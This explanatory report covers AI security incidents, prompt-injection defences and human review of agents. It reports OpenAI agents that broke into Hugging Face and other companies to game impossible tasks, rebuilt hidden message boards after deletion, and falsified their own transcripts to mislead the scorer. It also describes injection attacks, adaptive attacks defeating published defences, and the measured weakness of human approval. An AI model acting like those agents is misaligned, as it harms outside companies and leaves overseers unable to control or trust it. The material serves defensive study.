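Over a weekend, the agents reached several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, which are groups of linked servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and check whether the intrusion had exposed customer or partner data. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure,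 and Fortune (2026) reports that they reached another technology company, Modal Labs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort alerts. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It learned this only when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

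OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. Agents started leaving each other messages in May, and in early July their activity caused an outage of the shared software. Willison's timeline shows that OpenAI responded by deleting the messages, cancelling the compromised credentials and repairing the flaw that the agents had used. Within days, new agents had set up another message board. The agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to look for a way round them, which the software repair did not address.

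CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, says OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. The agents mostly used familiar weaknesses, including software flaws and credentials that gave access to further systems, and a skilled human team could have used them too. But no human team had any reason to attack Hugging Face for clues about a test score. OpenAI also says that guardrails it uses in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, a control the company already had might have caught the attack much sooner.

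### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Objective harmed | Where the weakness lay | Conventional or specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Confidentiality | Technology (intruders in the supplier's systems) and processes (one supplier held tokens for hundreds of clients) | Conventional |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Confidentiality, in a demonstration | Technology (a model that obeyed an email, and a browser that sent data out) | Mainly specific to AI |
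| Vercel, 2026 | Confidentiality | People (an employee granted every permission) and processes (nobody had to review the connection) | Conventional |
| Gym booking, 2026 | Integrity, and availability for the displaced customer | Technology (the agent's shortcut and a system that accepted it) and processes (nobody approved the changes) | Both |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Confidentiality at Hugging Face, and integrity and availability at OpenAI | Technology at both companies and processes at OpenAI (an incomplete response to earlier signs) | Both |

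The entries in the last column depend on which missing safeguard one counts. A model that behaved as its developers intended would have prevented the harm in the EchoLeak, gym and Hugging Face cases. Stricter permissions, better isolation or tighter limits on outside connections would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in all five. People who see AI security as ordinary cybersecurity can therefore accurately cite all five cases as support, while people who worry about learned models can accurately cite three.

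Conventional controls have the better record for a company deciding what to fix first, but they help less in predicting who will attack or why. A security team at Hugging Face could have closed the gaps in its systems without foreseeing that an AI laboratory's test would find them. But an OpenAI team that planned only for human intruders would have been watching for the wrong threat.

The Vercel case supports the view that staff practices matter most, and OpenAI's response to the outage supports it to some extent. None of the five incidents involves an employee pasting customer data into a public chatbot, although Verizon's figures on staff use suggest there is plenty of opportunity for it. Such a leak may never be discovered.

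### Incidents that go unrecorded

These five cases are well known because they were unusual or affected well-known companies, so the proportions among them are weak evidence about incidents in general. IBM's study can't provide representative proportions for incidents like these either. Only the Drift theft could have contributed to its 2026 figures, because the Vercel, gym and Hugging Face incidents came to light after February 2026 and EchoLeak had no known victims. The gym case would not have qualified in any year, because the study covers only breaches that put at least a few thousand records at risk. An agent that cancels a booking, deletes a file or pays the wrong person may do harm without putting any records at risk, so the study would miss it.

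Demonstrated flaws are also hard to weigh, because attacks that use them may go unnoticed. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is reassuring because the company could search its own logs. A smaller company that runs an assistant may keep no record of which emails contributed to an answer. If someone had used a similar flaw there, the employee would have seen an ordinary reply and the security team would probably have had nothing to investigate. The lack of reported victims is therefore stronger evidence that a flaw has not been exploited when the system keeps such records.

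Slow detection and containment also keep recent attacks out of incident studies. Organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. At that pace, a company breached in January 2026 would not have contained the breach until September. A study that closed in February could not have included many of the attacks on agents that companies installed during the winter.

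What organisations find depends on their tools. An investigator can list a server's settings or an account's permissions months after an attack, but a prompt injection may leave only one odd email among thousands. An investigator who finds a badly configured cloud service may also accept it as the explanation and stop looking. Some of the 27% that IBM attributes to cloud configuration could therefore reflect how easy such faults are to find. Organisations may also report AI attacks that did not happen. In 2025, 24% of organisations with an AI-related incident reported model inversion, but it is unclear how they identified it, since such an attack can look like a customer asking a lot of questions.

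Better detection could explain part of the rise in shadow AI incidents. However, IBM found that the share of organisations reporting regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%, which counts against this explanation. Companies may have found more incidents by other means, such as software that flags data going to chatbots. Even after an investigation, 11% of the organisations that suffered a malicious attack in the 2026 study could not tell whether the attackers had used AI.

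The record of the Hugging Face incident has gaps, even though few intrusions have received so much attention. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the examined logs does not prove that no data left. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they were so long that it had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, because they expected the scorer to examine them. METR found falsified entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

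METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions with future incidents in mind, because a report that AI developers found too damaging might discourage them from letting investigators in again.

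## Can an AI component be protected from hostile input?

Incident records leave out most failed attacks and probably many successful ones. Tests fill part of that gap, because testers know what they sent to a model and can count how often it worked. Recent tests of agents mostly concern prompt injection. In some tests, fewer than 1% of attempts now succeed against the newest models, so some people expect training and filtering to make the problem tolerable, as spam filters did for junk mail. Others assume that some hostile text will always get through, and want systems that limit what it can do.

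Many organisations do some of both. They differ over which defence they would trust with something valuable.

### Ranking instructions and filtering text

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns, such as a web page. Developers produce many conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked text. After such training, the model should follow a retailer's instruction to limit refunds to €50, even if an email says there is no limit this week. The ranking only works if the model identifies the source correctly, but Ye and colleagues found that models infer the source largely from how a text sounds.

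A second group of defences works on the text itself. Software can put markers in the prompt to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and tell the model to treat the untrusted part only as information. It can also pass each email through a filter, usually a smaller model that estimates whether the text contains an injection, and hold back suspicious emails. Some filters instead check the model's tool calls and block dangerous ones.

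Filters also block emails from honest customers. Suppose the mailbox receives 1,000 emails a day, one of them hostile, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. It will then hold back about eleven emails a day, ten of them from customers asking for help with a parcel. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also delays more customers.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, security specialists quoted in Willison (2025), doubt that any of these measures can work. They argue that attackers can copy the markers or claim a higher rank, and that a second model gives attackers another target to deceive. Copied markers seem easier to stop than this suggests, since ordinary code can delete them from incoming email, but a model may still follow an instruction that carries no marker.

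### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests prove little, because a real attacker who fails will change the attack. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adjusted after failed attempts. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model.

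The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although previously reported success rates for attacks on most of the 12 were near zero.

| Defence against injection | Earlier or fixed attacks | Attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted part | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
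| Filters (four products or models) | Not given here | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Running the task twice and comparing the tool calls (MELON) | Not given here | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

People did even better than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online contest. On a subset of the tasks, they collectively succeeded in all cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

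Unlike a fraudster writing to a retailer, these attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores when attacking them. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be beaten, and say they did not study how hard it was to beat. Their percentages also describe the result of a long search, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95 of the first 100 emails would work. The researchers still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

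A low attack success rate on a standard test is weak evidence that a defence is safe, because the same defence can have a rate of 2% on that test and 96% against someone who tries harder.

The same paper describes a more hopeful precedent. Researchers found that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed to protect them, but training them against attacks that kept improving gave real protection, at least against the kinds of attack used in the training. Developers of language models have started to do something similar.

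### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through competition between models to find attacks, so that the company can fix the weaknesses before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used tests. Its newer models seem to be improving, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

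The route of the attack makes a large difference. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's October figures for another model were 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which arrives in outside content such as a web page. Those figures imply failure rates of about 0.01% and 2.87%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect rate matters more for the support mailbox if its software fetches each email as outside content.

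The table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model in September. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect incoming text before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Task | Source of the attacks | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | With them |
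|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (Gray Swan benchmark) | Fixed set from public contests | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Operating a computer screen | Automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Attacks that had worked on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | Automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

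A buyer could accurately be told that attacks on this model succeed 0.1% of the time or 57% of the time, depending mostly on the attacker and the task. The results for Claude Opus 5 show the attacker's effect most clearly, because the scenarios stayed the same. The first automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on that model, and the stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

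Anthropic regards the coding tests as deliberately harsh. The attacker practised on the same scenarios it was then tested on and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker does not know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every failure. These differences are a reasonable argument against treating the 57% result as a forecast. They matter less for a product that thousands of companies run with the same settings, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private.

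Nearly all the successful attacks in the coding tests went through an older model, which answers when Anthropic's separate safeguard against hacking misuse is triggered. In the test with the stronger attacker, the safeguard diverted about 64% of requests to this older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is encouraging for the newest model, although the diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. It's less encouraging for customers, who get whichever model the service selects.

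The zero success rate in the browser test also needs careful interpretation. It comes from 1,100 attempts, ten in each of 110 scenarios. When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is 0.27%. People had also developed the attacks against an older model and had not tuned them to this one.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which an outside security firm ran, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant rival model. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%. However, Anthropic published the comparison, and the models may not have had equivalent safeguards switched on.

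The numbers go out of date quickly. Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but it also reports that the new model follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier ones. Anthropic had also replaced Fable 5.1 by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attacks by outsiders still succeed against leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, from every provider covered by *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated office work from the security vendor PromptArmor.

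### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker can send any number of emails to a public mailbox, so even a 0.1% success rate per email can be unsafe. If each hostile email succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
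|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |

Five hundred emails cost almost nothing to send. Spread over a month, they come to about 17 a day, which someone with a busy mailbox might not notice. If developers make a model ten times more robust, the attacker has to send roughly ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That adds little protection if the attacker uses a program to send them, though it does help against someone who types each message by hand.

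Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's coding results give an idea of how far off the assumption is. With safeguards on, the first automated attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt in every scenario had had that chance, at least one of the 200 attempts would have succeeded in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. In fact, at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all 200 failed in the other 22.

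The simple calculation was therefore too pessimistic for more than half of the scenarios and too optimistic for the other 18, where all the successes fell. The average success rate in those 18 was about 4.6%, which gives an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A retailer can't tell from the published average which group its own mailbox resembles, so it would have to test its own prompt, tools and typical emails.

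Detecting failed attempts also lowers the attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the retailer notices each failed attempt and permanently blocks the attacker with probability *d*, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). When *d* is 5%, that chance is about 2% if *p* is 0.1% and about 17% if *p* is 1%, however many emails the attacker plans to send. Under these assumptions, noticing failed attempts is worth as much as making the AI model more robust.

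A blocked sender can open a new email account in minutes, so blocking doesn't keep an attacker out for good. An attacker can also send one email to each of 1,000 companies that use the same assistant. If each email has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%, and each company sees only one odd message.

Whether this risk is acceptable depends on what an attacker gains by succeeding. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and refunds are capped at €50, 500 attempts cost the retailer €25 on average, probably less than it loses to breakage. If one success exposes every customer's correspondence, the same 500 attempts have a 39% chance of exposing it, which is far too high.

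### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

A third family of defences limits what can happen if hostile text fools the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six designs that restrict what an agent can do.

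| Pattern | How it works | Example in the support mailbox | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It sends a returns label or passes the email to staff | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text | It looks up an order, then writes a reply | Change what the reply says |
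| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | It sorts each email into one of five queues | End up in the wrong queue |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | The second model extracts the order number | Supply a false order number |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | See below | Supply false values to the program |
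| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's words once the model has chosen an action | The model writes its reply without the email in the prompt | Influence the choice of action |

The best-known example of the fifth pattern is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. Adapted to the mailbox, it would begin before any email arrives. The retailer gives a planning model its refund policy and a list of tools, and the model writes a short program along these lines:

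```
claim = read_email(email, fields = [order_number, reason])
order = find_order(claim.order_number, account = sender)
if claim.reason == "damaged" and order.price <= 50:
    refund(order, to = order.original_card)
    reply(order.customer, template = "refund sent")
```

When an email comes in, ordinary software runs the program one line at a time. The first line passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and may return only an order number and one reason from a short list. The software stores those two values under the name "claim". The planning model never sees these values or the email. The second line looks for the order in the sender's account, and the third checks the reason and the price. The fourth pays the refund to the card the customer originally used, and the fifth sends a standard reply.

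Suppose a fraudster writes that a manager has approved refunds on all open orders, payable to a new account. Even if the reading model treats the message as true, it can return only an order number and a reason, and the program has no line that pays anyone else. Because the program specifies where each value comes from, the retailer can also add rules in ordinary code, such as one that blocks account numbers in emails from reaching the payment tool.

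As with a parameterised query, the stranger's text can only fill in values. The fraudster therefore can't trigger an action that the program leaves out, however persuasive the email is or however many times they try.

Hostile input can still affect the slots that the reading model fills. A customer can lie about a broken lamp, and a well-crafted email might get the model to return "damaged" when the customer never said so. The fraudster then has about as much power as someone lying on a web form, a risk retailers already manage. Letting the model write free text is more dangerous. If it also drafts the reply and can see internal notes, a hostile email could get those notes into the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a model without tools can still leak any sensitive data it has been shown. The program's standard reply avoids this but is impersonal.

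The larger drawback is that some emails fit no program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an assistant that manages its owner's inbox to lose little usefulness, since the owner gives the instructions and a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. A support mailbox is harder because the agent's job is to act on strangers' requests. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived cracked, that she would rather have the green one, and that she is moving house on Friday. An unrestricted agent might handle all of that in a minute, but the program above can only refund the lamp or do nothing.

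Letting the planning model read the email and write a program for it would bring back the original weakness, because hostile text could then influence the commands. The retailer can instead prepare more programs for common requests and leave the rest to employees. If the programs covered 85% of 1,000 daily emails, staff would still have 150 to answer.

### Lowering privileges to those of the writer

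Under the rule that David C passed on, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. This helps somewhat with the emails that don't fit. The agent can read the email about the cracked lamp freely and choose its own steps, such as ordering the green lamp and changing the address, because the customer could do the same on the website.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for a furniture shop's chatbot. Either customers supply their own credentials before the bot acts, or the system blocks access to every other customer's data during the conversation. A customer who then injects instructions gains little, because the bot can't do anything that the customer can't. The main remaining risks they see are that an outsider tricks a customer into pasting hostile text, which could send that customer's data elsewhere, and that the bot says something embarrassing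 in public.

A website chatbot can identify customers by their login, but an assistant that answers email has only what the email claims, and a sender's address can be forged or belong to a hacked account. Applied strictly, the rule therefore gives the assistant the privileges of a stranger, which are close to none. The retailer could reply with a link that asks the customer to log in and confirm the request. This adds a step for customers, but it would also have stopped a good deal of fraud when staff handled the mailbox.

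The rule is harder to apply when a prompt contains text from several authors. A customer may forward a courier's message, and the order record may contain a note that another system wrote. The safe reading of the rule is that the agent's privileges drop to those of the least trusted author. An agent that reads many sources would soon be unable to do anything, so in practice someone has to decide which sources count as trusted, and a mistake in that decision undoes the protection.

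### Evidence that would settle the question

The obvious evidence that training or filters can protect an AI component would be a defence that strong attackers fail to beat. According to Nasr and colleagues, a convincing test needs attackers, including skilled people, who know how the defence works, adapt to it and have generous resources. They point out that surviving even such a test does not prove that a defence is secure.

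How much such a test could reassure the retailer depends on the harm it fears. Suppose it expects 5,000 hostile emails a year and wants less than a 1% chance that any of them exposes its customers' correspondence. Attacks must then succeed less than about twice in a million attempts. To show that under the 3/*n* rule, the retailer would need around 1.5 million attempts with no successes, and the result would cover only attackers no better than those in the test. A success rate of 0.1% is good enough for €50 refunds, and the best results of 2026 suggest that this is achievable for some tasks. The optimists may therefore be right about small, reversible losses, but they may never be able to show that they are right about large ones.

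Published figures would be easier to use if developers reported them consistently. The retailer needs the attack success rate per attempt, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the attacker could adapt. It also needs results for the service as sold, including any older model that handles some of the requests.

It is still unclear how much work the restrictive designs can do. A retailer could test this by running a few thousand old emails through both an unrestricted agent and a set of fixed programs, and counting how many each handled correctly. It could then add hostile emails and compare the damage. If the programs handled nearly as many emails as the agent, there would be little reason to give the model more freedom. If they handled only half as many, the retailer would have to estimate what automating the rest was worth,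 and managers who bought the assistant to save on staff might well choose the riskier design.

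## Do human approval and review catch an AI component's errors?

A retailer that chooses the riskier design will probably require a person to approve the assistant's most dangerous actions. For example, the assistant prepares a €400 refund, and an employee reads a short summary and clicks "approve" or "reject". Most official guidance on agents relies on this arrangement somewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, and suggest checkpoints for system resets and the deletion of critical records.

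Human approval can stop an irreversible action before it happens, whereas a log helps only afterwards. It also makes somebody responsible for the decision, and it requires no trust in the model as long as ordinary code withholds the money until the employee approves the refund. The six agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that a fraudster has deceived could classify its own refund as routine.

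All of this depends on the employee rejecting bad requests. If the employee approves almost everything, a fraudster who deceives the assistant also gets a named employee's genuine approval, which makes the refund look more legitimate than it would without the check.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether 303 people would notice that someone had manipulated the agent they were working with. Each participant completed three realistic tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering email. In the recruitment task, one CV contained a hidden instruction like the one in David C's example. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

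Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of all participants said they often checked AI output.

The alerts helped most when checking was easy. They raised the share of participants who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task that required comparing itineraries. The method favours the alerts, because a real product would first have to recognise which outputs are suspicious. Some participants who missed the manipulation trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign that the designer was careful.

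These participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had told them to look for attacks. An employee whose job is to approve refunds should do better, but reviewing mostly legitimate requests for hours causes a different problem.

### Approval fatigue

People can click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, although many of those rejections may be about preferences rather than safety.

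A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's programming agent. Of these, 720 would have needed a user's permission, and an automated reviewer refused seven of the 720. A perfectly attentive person who agreed with that reviewer would have approved 99% of the requests.

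Planting a dangerous request is a better test of human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

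The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who clicked through 50 requests may also have been hasty from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, which now replaces most permission requests with an automated check by default. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher than the measured rate for people to stop most dangerous commands.

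The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 of the 1,053. However, an automated reviewer is also a model, so relying on it gives up the advantage of human approval, which doesn't require trusting a model. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's automated reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

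Frequent requests also lead people to remove the check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the request included too little information about what the action would do.

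### Losing the skill to take over

A reviewer also needs enough skill to recognise a bad request and to do the work when the agent cannot. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the experience they need to step in.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much skill can matter. The researchers asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's work contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants failed to resolve the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

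Beginners resolved 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Programming expertise seems to have helped, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

The study compares people with different levels of skill and does not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that using an agent erodes skill. It does suggest what an organisation would lose if that happened. An employee at the retailer who has not handled a refund in a year may still know the policy, but may have forgotten that couriers photograph every damaged parcel and not think to ask why a claim has no photograph.

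Attention can fade much faster than skill. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a defect-free task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a single success is enough to make people relax.

### What this means in industrial plants

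Losing skill and attention can have physical consequences where an AI component helps run a waterworks or a power station. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives guidance on using AI with operational technology, the computers that monitor and control such equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

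| Concern | The agencies' advice | Effect on availability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' skills | Keep manual skills in practice, and train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses | Operators who cannot run the equipment by hand may have to leave it idle when the AI fails | Operators may miss a danger that the AI has missed |
| Alarms | Keep false alarms rare and give operators the context | A false alarm can stop a plant that is working normally | Repeated alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes |
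| Explanations | Ask for clear reasons, and consider models that people can interpret | Staff take longer to find a fault, so recovery is slower | Operators may act on a recommendation that they cannot check |
| Manual fallback | Set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control | The plant can keep running without the AI | Operators can remove the AI from control before it causes harm |

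The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, partly to keep operators trained for emergencies. But they warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. They do not settle whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

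A switch to manual control is useful only if somebody on the night shift can still operate the pumps. Conventional automation is a safer fallback in that respect because it relies less on skills that staff may have lost, but somebody has to maintain it while the AI is in use.

The retailer's employee can leave a doubtful refund until tomorrow, but waiting may be dangerous when a plant operator is unsure about a proposed change in pressure. A plant therefore needs a safe state that it can enter without anyone's approval, for example by closing a valve when a conventional sensor's reading passes a fixed limit.

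### How often a harmful request gets through

Suppose the retailer's assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. That is an average of one harmful request every five working days. A reviewer who catches 80% of them would still approve one about every 25 working days.

If the reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, one would get through about every 5.8 working days, compared with every five without a reviewer. The retailer would get very little protection from paying someone to click 200 times a day.

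Now suppose only ten of the 200 requests are high-impact, such as large refunds or changes to a customer's account, and the rest are small refunds. The retailer lets the small refunds through automatically and requires approval only for the ten. With more time for each request, the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table uses an assumed rate of one harmful request in 1,000 for both groups.

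| Requests that need approval | Share of harmful requests caught | A harmful high-impact request gets through every | A harmful small refund gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 working days | 5.3 working days |
| All 200 | 80% | 500 working days | 26 working days |
| All 200 | 13.6% | 116 working days | 6.1 working days |
| The ten high-impact ones | 95% | 2,000 working days | 5.3 working days |

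Serious mistakes happen about once every eight years, compared with once every two years when a reviewer checks every request and catches 80% of mistakes. But more small mistakes get through. At €50 each, the harmful small refunds would cost an average of €9.50 a day without review and €1.90 with it. Reviewing 190 requests to save €7.60 is a poor use of somebody's time.

The improvement depends on attention rising to 95%, and the evidence that it would is weak. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If employees reviewing the ten high-impact requests refused harmful ones at that rate, one would get through every 120 working days, barely better than every 100 without review. Having fewer requests makes careful review possible, but employees also need the means and a reason to do it.

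The calculation also treats harmful requests as accidents that arrive at random. A fraudster can send them late on a Friday or make them resemble requests that employees usually approve, so reviewers may well catch fewer of them.

### What a reviewer needs

Better information makes a large difference to whether reviewers catch errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't detect the problem from the request alone.

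The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
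| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Whether arranging them better also helped is uncertain, because the true difference between the last two screens, estimated at about eight percentage points, could plausibly be zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. On average, half the requests they saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than an employee who sees one unsafe request a week. The short description is closest to common practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a bare command on a single line.

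A clearer display can also give reviewers false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The result is still a reason to measure which errors reviewers catch, not just whether they like the display.

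Reviewers need time as well. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals take nearly two hours of uninterrupted reading a day. With only ten requests, the same time would allow 11 minutes each. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This may be because careful people take longer, so giving hasty reviewers more time would not necessarily help them catch more defects.

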